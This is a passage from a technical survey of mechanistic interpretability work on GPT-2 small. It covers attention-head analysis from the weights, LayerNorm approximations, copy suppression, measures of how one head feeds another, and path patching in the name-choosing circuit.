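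In heads 3, 4, 6 and 7, a token from the end of a word gives high scores to tokens that could begin the word. Head 6 does this mainly for foreign or invented names and for programming syntax, and its position line is flatter than the other three heads'. Heads 1, 5 and 10 favour earlier copies of the current token, except that in head 10 personal pronouns favour words they might refer to. Heads 0, 2 and 8 seem to favour words that settle which topic an ambiguous fragment belongs to. For instance, " Aber" could begin Abercrombie, a clothing retailer, or Aberforth, a Harry Potter character, and head 2 gives high scores to words from either context.

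The analyst tentatively put head 11 in this topic group, having found less structure in it than in any other head. The analyst did not assign head 9 to a group. It ranks the current token 49,125th out of 50,257 on average, and gives its highest scores to tokens moderately similar to the current one.

One person assigned these labels by reading lists of tokens, and the lists come from extreme cases. A head might behave differently on the ordinary words that make up most of a text.

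### Whether relative values survive

In one example, the analyst found that the approximate scores were consistently 0.5 to 1 lower than the true ones. This made it unclear how such an approximation could be acceptable, yet practically every project that analyses weights ignores LayerNorm or at most folds its linear part into the neighbouring matrices. Kamoda and colleagues describe the earlier literature similarly, but also mention the option of removing LayerNorm from the model.

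The analyst's defence is that the missing correction is almost constant for each of the products, and that softmax doesn't depend on the absolute size of its inputs. Conclusions about relative values should therefore survive. This is only partly right. Softmax ignores a constant that is *added* to every score, but a wrong scale *multiplies* the scores. In this layer, the folded attention score with its two divisors splits into six terms. With $M = \tilde W_Q^{\top}\tilde W_K$ for the QK circuit and $u = \tilde W_K^{\top}\tilde b_Q$ for the effect of the query's biases, it is

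$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{64}}\left(\frac{e_i^{\top}Me_j + e_i^{\top}Mp_j + p_i^{\top}Me_j + p_i^{\top}Mp_j}{s_i\,s_j} + \frac{u^{\top}e_j + u^{\top}p_j}{s_j}\right)$$

The query's scale, $s_i$, acts as a temperature on only the first fraction, so an error in $s_i$ changes the relative size of the two fractions and can change which key gets the highest score.

The key's scale, $s_j$, differs from key to key, so it can directly change how the keys rank. Suppose two keys score 10 and 9 before division by $s_j$, and their scales are 1.25 and 1. Their true scores are 8 and 9, which gives the second key 73% of the attention the two share. If both are divided by the average scale of 1.125 instead, the scores are 8.9 and 8, and the first key gets 71%.

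The defence holds for the analyst's example, in which a particular key token would score higher if it were closer to the query. The token is fixed in that case, and the position variance hardly changes except at the two ends of the context window, so the scale hardly changes either. But the hand analysis also assumes that a head prefers the token with the higher token score unless it is too far back, with the limit given by the difference in token scores divided by the slope of the position line. In the exact model that slope is divided by $s_j$, so it depends on the key token. Rare tokens tend to have embeddings with a higher variance (the rank correlation between variance and frequency is −0.63, according to Kamoda and colleagues). The line is therefore flatter for rare tokens than for common ones, and no single rate for trading distance against content applies to a whole head.

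The lengths of the token embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.44 (variance 0.19), about one eighth of the typical length of roughly 3.5. The LayerNorm scale varies less than that because position contributes a nearly constant part of it. An advantage of 20 from position might therefore be wrong by up to 2.5 for an unusual token.

The errors in the analyst's example are smaller, and the part common to all keys drops out in the softmax, which leaves a spread of at most 0.5. If that spread applies to the scores as they enter the softmax, it can change the ratio between two attention weights by up to 65%. If it applies before the division by $\sqrt{64}$, the change is at most 6%. LayerNorm probably doesn't affect the labels for the heads, because they rest on the extremes of a wide range, but it can affect the exact shape of an attention pattern.

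### The exact table of scales

In this layer, nobody needs to average the scale at all. For token $t$ at position $i$ it is

$$s(t,i) = \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(e_t) + \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(e_t,p_i) + \varepsilon}$$

where the variances and the covariance run over the 768 entries of each vector. The full table has 51,463,168 entries, one for each possible input. The two lists of variances are trivial to compute, and one matrix multiplication gives all the covariances. It takes about 40 billion multiplications, well under a second on a modern graphics card, and the finished table fits into about 200 megabytes.

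With this table, we can compute the exact score between any two tokens at any positions from six numerators and two scales. The largest set of numerators is the table over pairs of tokens, but a program can calculate its entries on demand from two much smaller matrices. Dropping the covariance and adding the two variances would still be better than averaging, and would require 51,281 numbers instead of the 51 million. Given the measurement by Kamoda and colleagues, the scale should then be wrong by about 2% or less on average.

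The exact treatment also loses the separation between tokens and positions, so one can't fully describe a position's contribution without specifying the token. LayerNorm gives the combined vector a fixed length, so when one part's share of the variance grows, the other's shrinks. Suppose a typical token and a typical position each have variance 1 (the real values differ), so that each supplies half of the normalised vector's variance. For a rare token with variance 1.5, the token's share rises to 60%, and the position part of the vector gets about 11% shorter. At a first position with variance 8, an ordinary token supplies only a ninth of the variance, and its part of the vector is less than half as long as at a typical position. The hand analyst described this effect, called it lateral inhibition, and deliberately left it out to keep the two parts independent.

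### Exact scales and split words

Kamoda and colleagues studied how GPT-2 handles words that its tokenizer splits into pieces. For example, it splits "sapiens" into " sap" and "iens", neither of which means much alone. According to the detokenization hypothesis, the early layers combine such pieces into a representation of the whole word. Earlier evidence for this came from running models on chosen words or from training small classifiers on their activations. Kamoda and colleagues looked for evidence in the weights of the first attention layer.

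They start from the six-term formula above. Its terms match those in the hand analysis, except that folding merges the LayerNorm bias with the query bias, which reduces eight terms to six. They call the four terms with both scales comparison terms, because each depends on the query and key together. They call the other two, which depend only on the key, self-assertion terms.

For words split into several tokens, the most important term compares the current token with an earlier one. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and ranked every token in the vocabulary as a possible earlier token. For "iens", head 7 ranks " sap" first and "Al" (as in "Aliens") second. For " Einstein" it ranks " Albert" first, and for " chloride" its top eight include the tokens for aluminium, copper, vinyl, sodium and platinum.

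To go beyond examples, they counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and used AUROC to measure how well each head's scores distinguish the frequent pairs. AUROC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Head 7 averages 0.88, and head 5 is lowest at 0.29. Counting the pairs requires real text but does not require running the model.

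The position terms confirm the hand analysis. The self-assertion term rises steadily with position, the comparison of two positions rises and falls in waves, and together they favour nearby tokens. After the softmax the waves almost disappear. Because the exact scale depends on the token, a plot over positions has to assume some token at each one. For the wave term, Kamoda and colleagues drew three curves, using the average, largest and smallest scales across all tokens in the vocabulary. This effectively bounds how much LayerNorm can change the curve, which the half-averaged treatment does not do.

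At position 500, head 7's real attention to the nearest tokens is much as its position terms predict. Head 1's is not. Its token scores range from about −50 to 100, while its position scores stay between −40 and 0 over most of the text, so a distant matching token easily outscores a nearby token that doesn't match.

They also removed each of the six terms in turn and measured how much the attention pattern changed. The two terms that mix a token with a position mattered least, which supports analysing tokens and positions separately. The self-assertion of tokens mattered more than one might expect. In head 7, self-assertion has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so rare tokens attract attention whatever the query is.

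Many transformers send a lot of attention to the first token even when it is irrelevant, and such a token is called an attention sink. In GPT-2 small, the position numerator for the first token is negative, which should reduce the attention it gets. But LayerNorm divides the numerator by a scale that is exceptionally large at the first position, which brings it close to zero. To use invented numbers, if other positions score −12 and the first scores −12/3 = −4, the first position has the highest score. Kamoda and colleagues compare this to an if-then rule in which the division boosts the score if the key is at the first position, for every head and every query. In long texts the rising position line can outgrow the boost, as it does in head 7 at position 500.

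Replacing the scale with a single constant would remove this mechanism from the analysis. The half-averaged scale keeps it for the position part, whose own variance is still in the divisor, but leaves out the effect on the token part. Dividing by the large scale shrinks the token part, so the identity of the first token matters less.

The evidence for detokenization is incomplete. Attending from "iens" to " sap" is necessary for combining them in this layer, but the QK circuit doesn't show what the head copies or whether later layers build a word from it. Most words are also single tokens that need no assembly, so something must switch the mechanism off for them. Kamoda and colleagues note that they haven't found it.

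### Averages over the surrounding text

Gibson asks how the model recognises properties of a whole passage, such as its topic or its variety of English. The aim is to write the output of several heads as a weighted sum over all the earlier tokens, which requires separating tokens from positions. An earlier post, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT 2*, split the exponentiated attention score into a factor for position and a factor for content. The position factors alone give the attention pattern a head would have if all the tokens in the text were identical.

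LayerNorm stands in the way of that split, and Gibson's way around it is cleverer than averaging. Let $i$ be the attending position and $t_j$ the token at position $j$. The key at $j$ is approximately

$$\frac{\tilde W_K(e_j + p_j)}{s(t_j,j)} \;\approx\; \frac{\tilde W_K(e_j + p_i)}{s(t_j,i)} \;+\; \frac{\tilde W_K(p_j - p_i)}{\hat s_j}, \qquad \hat s_j = \sqrt{\frac{|p_j|^2 + C^2}{768}}$$

where $C$ is the midpoint of the range of token embedding lengths. The first term treats the token as if it stood at the attending position, with the exact scale it would have there. Given $i$, it depends only on the token. The second term corrects for the real position and depends only on position. The only crude scale is $\hat s_j$, and it divides a difference that is small for nearby positions and zero when $j = i$. The approximation is therefore best close to the attending position, where most heads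 in this layer put much of their attention.

Gibson tested the approximation on 100 texts from OpenWebText, for the six heads that the rest of the paper relies on. Compared with the true attention pattern, the approximate one typically moved 5% of the attention to other positions. This is a better test than comparing raw scores, as the hand analyst did, because it excludes any error the softmax cancels.

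With the key in two parts, the attention weight becomes

$$A_{ij} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_j \cdot c(t_j)}{\sum_{k\le i} \text{pos}_k \cdot c(t_k)}$$

Here $\text{pos}_j$ is the positional kernel, the weight position $j$ would get if all tokens were identical, and $c$ is a positive factor for each token. The kernels in the first layer come in three types. Some concentrate on the last few tokens, some spread widely and decay slowly, and some weight the whole text about equally. All of them depend little on the current token.

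The denominator still stands in the way of a simple weighted sum, because it depends on every token in the text. Gibson argues that it barely changes for heads with a broad kernel and weak preferences between tokens. If the tokens are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the denominator is an average of many random factors, and its variance is the variance of $c$ times $\sum_j \text{pos}_j^2$. Suppose the standard deviation of $c$ is half its mean. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over 200 tokens, the sum of squares is 1/200 and the denominator would vary by only 3.5%. For a head that spreads it over four tokens, the denominator would vary by 25%.

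Tokens in real text depend on one another, so Gibson also measured the denominators on 1,000 texts, at a fixed position and with " the" as the current token. The denominators clustered around a central value, but varied most in heads 0, 6 and 8. These heads emphasise stop words (very common words such as "the") to varying degrees, and texts differ in how many stop words they contain. Programming code produced outliers in heads 6 and 8.

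Gibson therefore measured the denominators on a single calibration text with an average density of stop words, then treated them as constants. Further simplifications give the six heads one shared kernel and make the scale of the next LayerNorm, before the MLP, depend only on the current token and its position. The result, which Gibson calls the contextual circuit, is a table of how much each token in the vocabulary, when it appears anywhere in the recent text, adds to the input of each of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP.

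To find neurons that respond to context, Gibson took the 20th-largest contribution to each neuron, ignoring signs, and set a threshold that at least 100 neurons passed. Most of these neurons have a recognisable theme. Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. The tokens that push it up most include " favour", " Labour", " BBC" and " whilst", and those that push it down include " favor", " mom", " color" and " Texas". Fragments such as " recogn" and " emphas" are also near the top, presumably because the vocabulary has whole tokens for "recognize" and "emphasize" but splits the British spellings. The calibration text needn't contain any of these words, since it is used only to calculate the denominators.

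The neuron labels, like the head labels, are interpretations of token lists. But this label is hard to dismiss, because the two lists contain the same words in different spellings. The calibration also can't easily create a false theme. A wrong denominator scales one head's whole contribution, but because the denominators are positive, it can't change whether a token raises or lowers a neuron through that head. The sum over all six heads could still change sign for tokens on which the heads disagree. The sizes are less reliable for program code, where the denominators of two heads are far from typical.

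### The same heads under different treatments

We can now check the hand analyst's labels against the other two analyses, which dealt with LayerNorm more carefully.

| Head | Label from the hand analysis | AUROC in Kamoda and colleagues | One of the six broad heads in Gibson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | completes words | 0.63 | no |
| 4 | completes words | 0.69 | no |
| 6 | completes names and code | 0.79 | yes |
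| 7 | completes words | 0.88 | no |
| 1 | same token | 0.40 | no |
| 5 | same token | 0.29 | no |
| 10 | same token | 0.62 | yes |
| 0 | topic | 0.73 | yes |
| 2 | topic | 0.55 | yes |
| 8 | topic | 0.44 | yes |
| 11 | topic, uncertain | 0.81 | no |
| 9 | none | 0.40 | yes |

All four word-completion heads rank frequent word pairs clearly better than chance, which supports their label. Two of the three same-token heads do worse than chance, as expected if they favour copies of the current token. None of the three heads with the steepest position lines in the hand analysis is in Gibson's set of broad heads, but head 6, which has a flatter line, is. Findings of this kind evidently don't depend much on how one treats the scale.

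The analyst's clearest miss is head 11. They saw almost no structure in it, yet only head 7 is better at picking out frequent pairs. They probably missed this because they read extreme cases, not because of LayerNorm, since their lists for head 11 were full of words from games and fiction. Heads 6, 9 and 10 have different labels, but Gibson can combine them with the topic heads into one average over the surrounding text. Both descriptions may be right, because the analyst looked at the query tokens with the strongest preferences, while Gibson fixed the query as " the". A head's short label therefore depends partly on which queries were chosen.

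An exact table of scales is possible for this attention layer's LayerNorm but not for any later one. The next LayerNorm, before the first MLP, also receives the output of all 12 heads, so its scale depends on the whole preceding text. Gibson could approximate this scale from the current token and position because it varies little once those are fixed.

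## Reading later layers from their weights

From the second layer on, a head's input at each position depends on all the text up to that position, and the possible texts are too numerous to list. There are about 2.5 billion with just two tokens, and each further token multiplies the number by 50,257.

Multiplying out the weights doesn't get much further. The sum over paths that Elhage and colleagues used for their one-layer model doesn't work with MLPs, because the GELU of a sum isn't the sum of the GELUs. Even without the MLPs, and with every attention pattern held fixed, a path can go through any one of 12 heads at each layer or skip the layer, which gives $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, paths through 12 layers. A path through $k$ heads also has $k+1$ LayerNorm divisors, one for each head and one before the unembedding. In the real model, the attention patterns also change with the outputs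 of earlier layers.

Researchers who work from the weights of later layers therefore look at one head, or one pair of heads, at a time. They study what a single head does to vocabulary tokens, or measure how strongly the later head in a pair reads the earlier head's output.

### Projecting a head onto the vocabulary

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extends the first layer's token-pair tables to every layer. This relies on all layers adding to the same residual stream. The logit lens multiplies that stream at any depth by the unembedding and treats the result as a provisional prediction. If we can interpret the stream in terms of tokens at every depth, we should be able to interpret the matrices that act on it the same way.

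Let $E$ be the 768 × 50,257 embedding matrix and $E'$ a matrix for which $EE' = I$. The vector $\hat x = E^{\top}x$ gives the stream's score for each token, and $E'^{\top}\hat x$ recovers $x$. The numerator of an attention score then becomes

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \hat x_i^{\top}\left(E'\, W_{QK}\, E'^{\top}\right)\hat x_j$$

The matrix in brackets has one entry for every pair of tokens. For the OV circuit, the corresponding matrix is $E^{\top} W_{OV} E'^{\top}$. This rewriting is exact, but Dar and colleagues then replace $E'$ with $E^{\top}$, which makes it approximate. In practice, people look at only the few highest of the 50,257 scores, and these represent the whole vector better with $E^{\top}$ than with an exact inverse.

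Most of their evidence comes from GPT-2 medium. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the change in its weights, they got words that express opinions about films.

Dar and colleagues ignore LayerNorm because, they argue, normalisation changes only the length of an update, not its direction. Dividing a single vector does preserve its direction, but the learned weights can change it, so we should still fold them in first. The argument also doesn't justify comparing the attention scores of different keys, because each key has its own divisor.

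In GPT-2 small, the raw embedding may also be the wrong vector to put on the input side. Because GPT-2 reuses the embedding as the unembedding, a token's embedding in the residual stream acts as a prediction that the same token comes next. Earlier circuit studies found that later components often rely more on the output of the first MLP than on the raw embedding. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Copy Suppression* by subtracting the token embedding from the stream right after the first MLP. Average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so on average the later layers do no worse without the raw embedding.

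They therefore use what they call the effective embedding, which is the output of the first MLP for a token when attention is switched off. It depends only on the token, so a program can compute it for all 50,257 tokens by running the MLP, without approximating the GELU. It leaves out the effect of the first layer's heads, which also change the MLP's input in real text.

### Copy suppression in head L10H7

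The later head explained most completely is L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting both from 0). Even without the MLPs, about 138 billion paths lead to its input. Studies of narrow tasks had found that this head lowers the logit of the correct answer. McDougall and colleagues explain this as copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head also contributes to self-repair, because it has nothing to suppress once an earlier copying head has been removed.

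To test the OV circuit, they assumed the head attends to a single token. If $M$ is the matrix of effective embeddings, each column of $W_U W_{OV} M$ shows how attending to one token changes every logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "their". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

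McDougall and colleagues used folded weights and ignored the remaining LayerNorm scales. This doesn't affect the test, because the scale at the attended position and the final scale each multiply the whole column by a positive number, which leaves the ranking within the column unchanged.

The test of L10H7's QK circuit used $W_U W_{QK} M$. The query is a token's unembedding vector, which stands for a confident prediction of that token, and the keys are effective embeddings. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the token itself. A head that simply matched similar vectors might give the same result, but the match was much weaker when effective embeddings were used on both sides. L10H7 therefore seems to attend to the token that the model is about to predict, not to the current one.

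The scale matters here because each row compares keys with different divisors. McDougall and colleagues rescaled every query and key vector to length $\sqrt{768}$, the length LayerNorm would give it if the residual stream contained nothing else. This computes the division exactly, but for an artificial input. In real text, a key's scale also depends on everything else the preceding ten layers have written at its position.

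The artificial input leaves out much of what affects the head's attention. When McDougall and colleagues took the cases where the head was most useful and reduced each key to its effective embedding, attention to the two most attended tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Reducing the query to a single unembedding vector also lowered attention in many cases. Something else in the query affects the head's attention, and they don't know what it represents.

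To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. From each attended token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5% of attended tokens that the logit lens ranked as most likely to come next, and replaced the rest with average outputs. They then compared the resulting predictions with the original model's, using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

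$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{divergence with only copy suppression kept}}{\text{divergence with the head's direct effect averaged out}}$$

The result was 76.9%. The head affects the loss mostly through its direct contribution to the logits, so ignoring its influence on later layers makes little difference.

That figure depends on a real run of the model as well as its weights. The 5% filter uses the model's predictions from that run, and the head keeps its real attention to whatever passes the filter. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention to each token using only the part of the query along that token's unembedding vector. This recovered 25% of the effect. The share rose to 61% when they included closely related tokens, such as " prison" for " prisons", and fitted two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

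Copy suppression accounts for 82% of L10H7's average effect on the loss, but only 45% if we count the size of each change regardless of its sign. The two halves of the procedure also preserve more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though L10H7 scores highest on the full procedure. We can safely conclude that copy suppression is the head's main function, but we can't predict from its weights how strongly it will act in a given text.

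### Measuring whether one head feeds another

The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced for their toy models, estimates from weights how much a later head reads of what an earlier head writes:

$$\text{CS}(W_2, W_1) = \frac{\|W_2 W_1\|_F}{\|W_2\|_F\,\|W_1\|_F}$$

$W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. $W_2$ is the later head's $W_{QK}^{\top}$ for queries, $W_{QK}$ for keys, or $W_{OV}$ for values. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

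A singular value decomposition shows what the score measures. It splits the earlier head into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes another, $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. It splits the later head in the same way, into components that read directions $r_l$ with strength $\tau_l$. Then

$$\text{CS}^2 = \frac{\sum_{k,l} \sigma_k^2\,\tau_l^2\,(r_l\cdot u_k)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2 \;\sum_l \tau_l^2}$$

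The squared score is therefore an average of the squared cosines between written and read directions, weighted towards strong directions. Two unrelated heads would score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the score too noisy to be useful in GPT-2 small. They tested it on heads known to work together in indirect object identification, including inhibition heads, which steer a later "mover" head away from copying the repeated name. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than pairs with a random head.

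Merullo and colleagues solved this by scoring each of the earlier head's 64 components separately. For a single component, the strength $\sigma_k$ cancels, leaving $\|W_2 u_k\|/\|W_2\|_F$, which measures how strongly the later head reads the direction $u_k$. A few components now stand out. Component 2 of inhibition head L8H6, for example, scores five standard deviations above that head's average with mover head L9H9. They could pick out much of the circuit from weights alone, but they judged this by eye and had to start from one component of a known inhibition head.

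They then tested the components in the running model. In most inhibition heads, deleting the top-scoring component weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%. Replacing an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its component's direction could switch the mover head from one name to the other. Positive and negative multiples selected a name by its position in the sentence, regardless of which name it was.

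Three such components together can point to items in a longer list. When the model had to name the missing item from a list of three, adjusting these components raised its accuracy from 64% to 86%. The experimenters used the position of the right answer to choose the values, so this demonstrates control over the mechanism rather than a practical way to improve the model.

The method failed for keys. L4H11 attends to the previous token and passes information to the keys of induction heads, but no single component of it stood out.

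Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, go the other way and count all 64 directions equally. Take the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head writes to and the one that the later head reads for its queries, keys or values. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

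$$\text{PK} = \|U^{\top}U'\|_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle among the directions that remain. If the subspaces share some dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, the Projection Kernel equals the number of shared dimensions. Two random subspaces of this size would score 5.33 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

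The Projection Kernel does find the link from L4H11 to induction heads. A signal spread thinly over many dimensions would explain both results, though nobody has confirmed this explanation.

To compare the two measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of the 144 heads with roles from the indirect object identification circuit, adding some previous-token and induction heads of their own. They ranked all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head and tested whether labelled heads appeared near the top. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A quarter of the heads have labels, so a random ranking should score roughly 0.25.

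| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

On this test, the composition score is hardly better than chance, and the Projection Kernel is clearly better but far from reliable. For values, two general-purpose similarity measures beat both, with scores above 0.4. A serious weakness of the test is that a measure scores well if it ranks labelled heads highly, whether or not the two heads in a pair interact. Yamagiwa and colleagues also acknowledge that the composition score might detect real connections that play no part in this one task.

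Across all pairs, the two measures agree fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a pair can enter this group by scoring highly on only one measure. Still, researchers usually look only at the top-ranked pairs, where the choice of measure largely determines what they find.

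### Folding and the missing scales

All of these measures can change when we fold LayerNorm, because folding stretches the directions that a head reads by different amounts. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the effect on the 60 strongest links, 20 each for queries, keys and values. After folding and centring, which don't change the model's output, 57 of the Projection Kernel's links were still in its top 60, compared with 16 of the composition score's.

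The folded version is more trustworthy because the original matrices leave out LayerNorm's learned weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues seem to have used the original weights for their main comparison, so it may understate how well the composition score can do. However, folding probably doesn't fix the score's problems, since Merullo and colleagues still found it noisy when using TransformerLens, which folded weights by default at the time. TransformerLens removed that default in September 2026, so researchers now have to request folding explicitly.

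The input-dependent scales don't change the composition score or the Projection Kernel, because multiplying a matrix by a positive number leaves both the same, but they can affect how well these scores reflect real influence.

After folding, every head receives a vector of the same length, so the earlier head's own scale doesn't limit how much it can write. The later head's scale divides what all the earlier heads write to that position by the same number, so it can't change which of them contributes most. But if the scale is 2 in one layer and 6 in another, the same written vector has three times as much effect in the layer where it is 2.

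| Measure | Comparison that the scales can't change | Comparison that they can change |
|---|---|---|
| OV table over the vocabulary | effects on different logits of attending to one token | effects of attending to different tokens |
| QK table over the vocabulary | signs of scores, leaving biases aside | ranking of keys for one query |
| Composition score or Projection Kernel | earlier heads that feed one later head | links into different layers |
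| Singular components | components of one head that feed one later head | links into different layers |

A list of the strongest links in the whole model, like the one used in the folding test, falls in the last column. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave a careful treatment of normalisation to future work, so we don't know how often the missing scales would change such a list. Even with the scales, the two scores wouldn't rank links by influence, because they also divide out each head's overall strength.

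### Possible connections and used ones

Weights show which connections the model could use. Whether it uses them on real text depends on where the earlier head attends, what information is there, and whether the later head reads from the position the earlier head wrote to. A connection with a high score may therefore rarely matter. For example, L4H7 has some of the highest Projection Kernel scores with other heads, both as a reader and as a writer. But when Yamagiwa and colleagues ran the model, they found that L4H7 mostly attends from each token to itself, so it may just pass on information that the residual stream already carries.

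Two heads can also be connected despite a weak score. Running the model had shown that heads that detect repeated tokens feed the keys of inhibition heads, but none of these links is among the Projection Kernel's 30 strongest for keys.

One remedy is to combine the weights with a small amount of real data. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite Franco and Crovella's 2024 method, which identifies circuits between heads from a single run of the model. They also cite a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues on how the singular vectors of QK matrices correspond to meaningful directions in the model's activations.

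Merullo and colleagues found that a search through the weights leaves much work to do. They searched for unknown heads that might influence mover head L9H9, and the strongest candidate was a component of L8H3. Deleting it hardly changed the mover head's choice between the two names, so they tested it on ordinary text, where L8H3 seemed to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In a test with 84 verb–noun pairs, for example, it attended strongly to "pork" after "eating" but not after "drinking". When they pushed the residual stream along the component's direction, the mover head's attention moved slightly on average, but the effect was inconsistent from one text to the next.

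## Circuits found by intervening on the running model

Researchers find out which connections GPT-2 small uses by changing its activations while it runs. They used this method to find the model's two best-known circuits, one for choosing a name and one for comparing years.

### Interventions on a pair of prompts

GPT-2 small should complete the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". We can pair this prompt with one that has the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The usual measure of what head L9H9 does at the final "to" of the first prompt is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

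Zero ablation replaces the head's output with 768 zeros and lets the rest of the model run. If a head writes roughly the same vector on every text, later components may rely on that vector as a constant, and deleting it would then disrupt them for reasons unrelated to names. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, suspect that this is why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

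They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over many prompts like the second one. The average keeps what these outputs have in common, such as the fact that the head is writing a name, but loses the particular name. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other text, often a random one. Activation patching does the same with a text chosen to isolate one difference. An output from the Alice-and-Bob prompt keeps the grammar but lacks the right names, while one from the first prompt with John and Mary swapped favours the wrong answer.

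After any of these changes, the model recomputes every later LayerNorm unless the researcher prevents it, so the intervention also changes the LayerNorm scale. Zero ablation tends to change the scale most. Mean ablation can also shrink it, because the average of many different vectors is shorter than a typical one.

The change also spreads through every later component. If we patch L8H6, L9H9 may attend to a different word, which may in turn alter L10H7, and the logit difference mixes all these effects. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to follow one route at a time. To measure how L8H6 affects the answer through the queries of L9H9, we run the model four times:

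1. Run the first prompt and record every activation.
2. Run the second prompt and record every activation.
3. Run the first prompt with L8H6's output from step 2 and every other head's output from step 1. Let the MLPs and LayerNorms recompute, and record the query that L9H9 would now form.
4. Run the first prompt again, replacing only L9H9's query with the recorded one. Let everything after it recompute.

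Any change in the logit difference must have passed from L8H6 to L9H9's query. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, we record the final residual stream in step 3 instead. This effect is broader than the one we get by removing a head's output from the final stream and recomputing only the last LayerNorm, because it includes the head's effect through later MLPs.

### Choosing between two names

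Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order. Over 100,000 prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the same task and considers that normal. The two papers may use different criteria, since a model can give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and still rank some other word above both.

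A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that carry out something like it. That is 18% of the model's heads, but only 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a token position, because each head matters at one position. (The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR conference site counts 28.)

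| Class | Heads | Active at | Mainly attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | word after first "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" | word after first "John" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
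| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final "to" | varies |

The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, here "John". The second "John" is the first position where the model can detect the repetition, and duplicate-token and induction heads record it there. The model must predict the name at the final "to", so S-inhibition heads move this information to that position, where name movers use it to attend to "Mary" and copy the name.

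Wang and colleagues worked out these steps in reverse. They first used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logits. Patching any of the three name movers sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching either negative name mover raised it. The name movers' attention to the correct name averaged 59%.

To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP and multiplied it by each head's OV matrix. They then applied the final LayerNorm and the unembedding. For all three name movers, the original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Negative name movers did the opposite of copying, and when the sign of their OV matrices was reversed, the name was in the top five 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues guessed that these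 heads hedge against confident mistakes. Later work gave a more specific account of one of them, L10H7, as a copy-suppression head.

Path patching into the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from "John". Patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". The four heads could be passing on which name to avoid or where it is in the sentence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues used activation patching, replacing the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences and recomputing the rest of the model. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

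| Name information | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The effects of the two kinds of information are nearly additive. If $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows, the logit difference is about $2.31p + 0.99t$. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name itself. The relevant position information seems to be the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because lengthening the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57.

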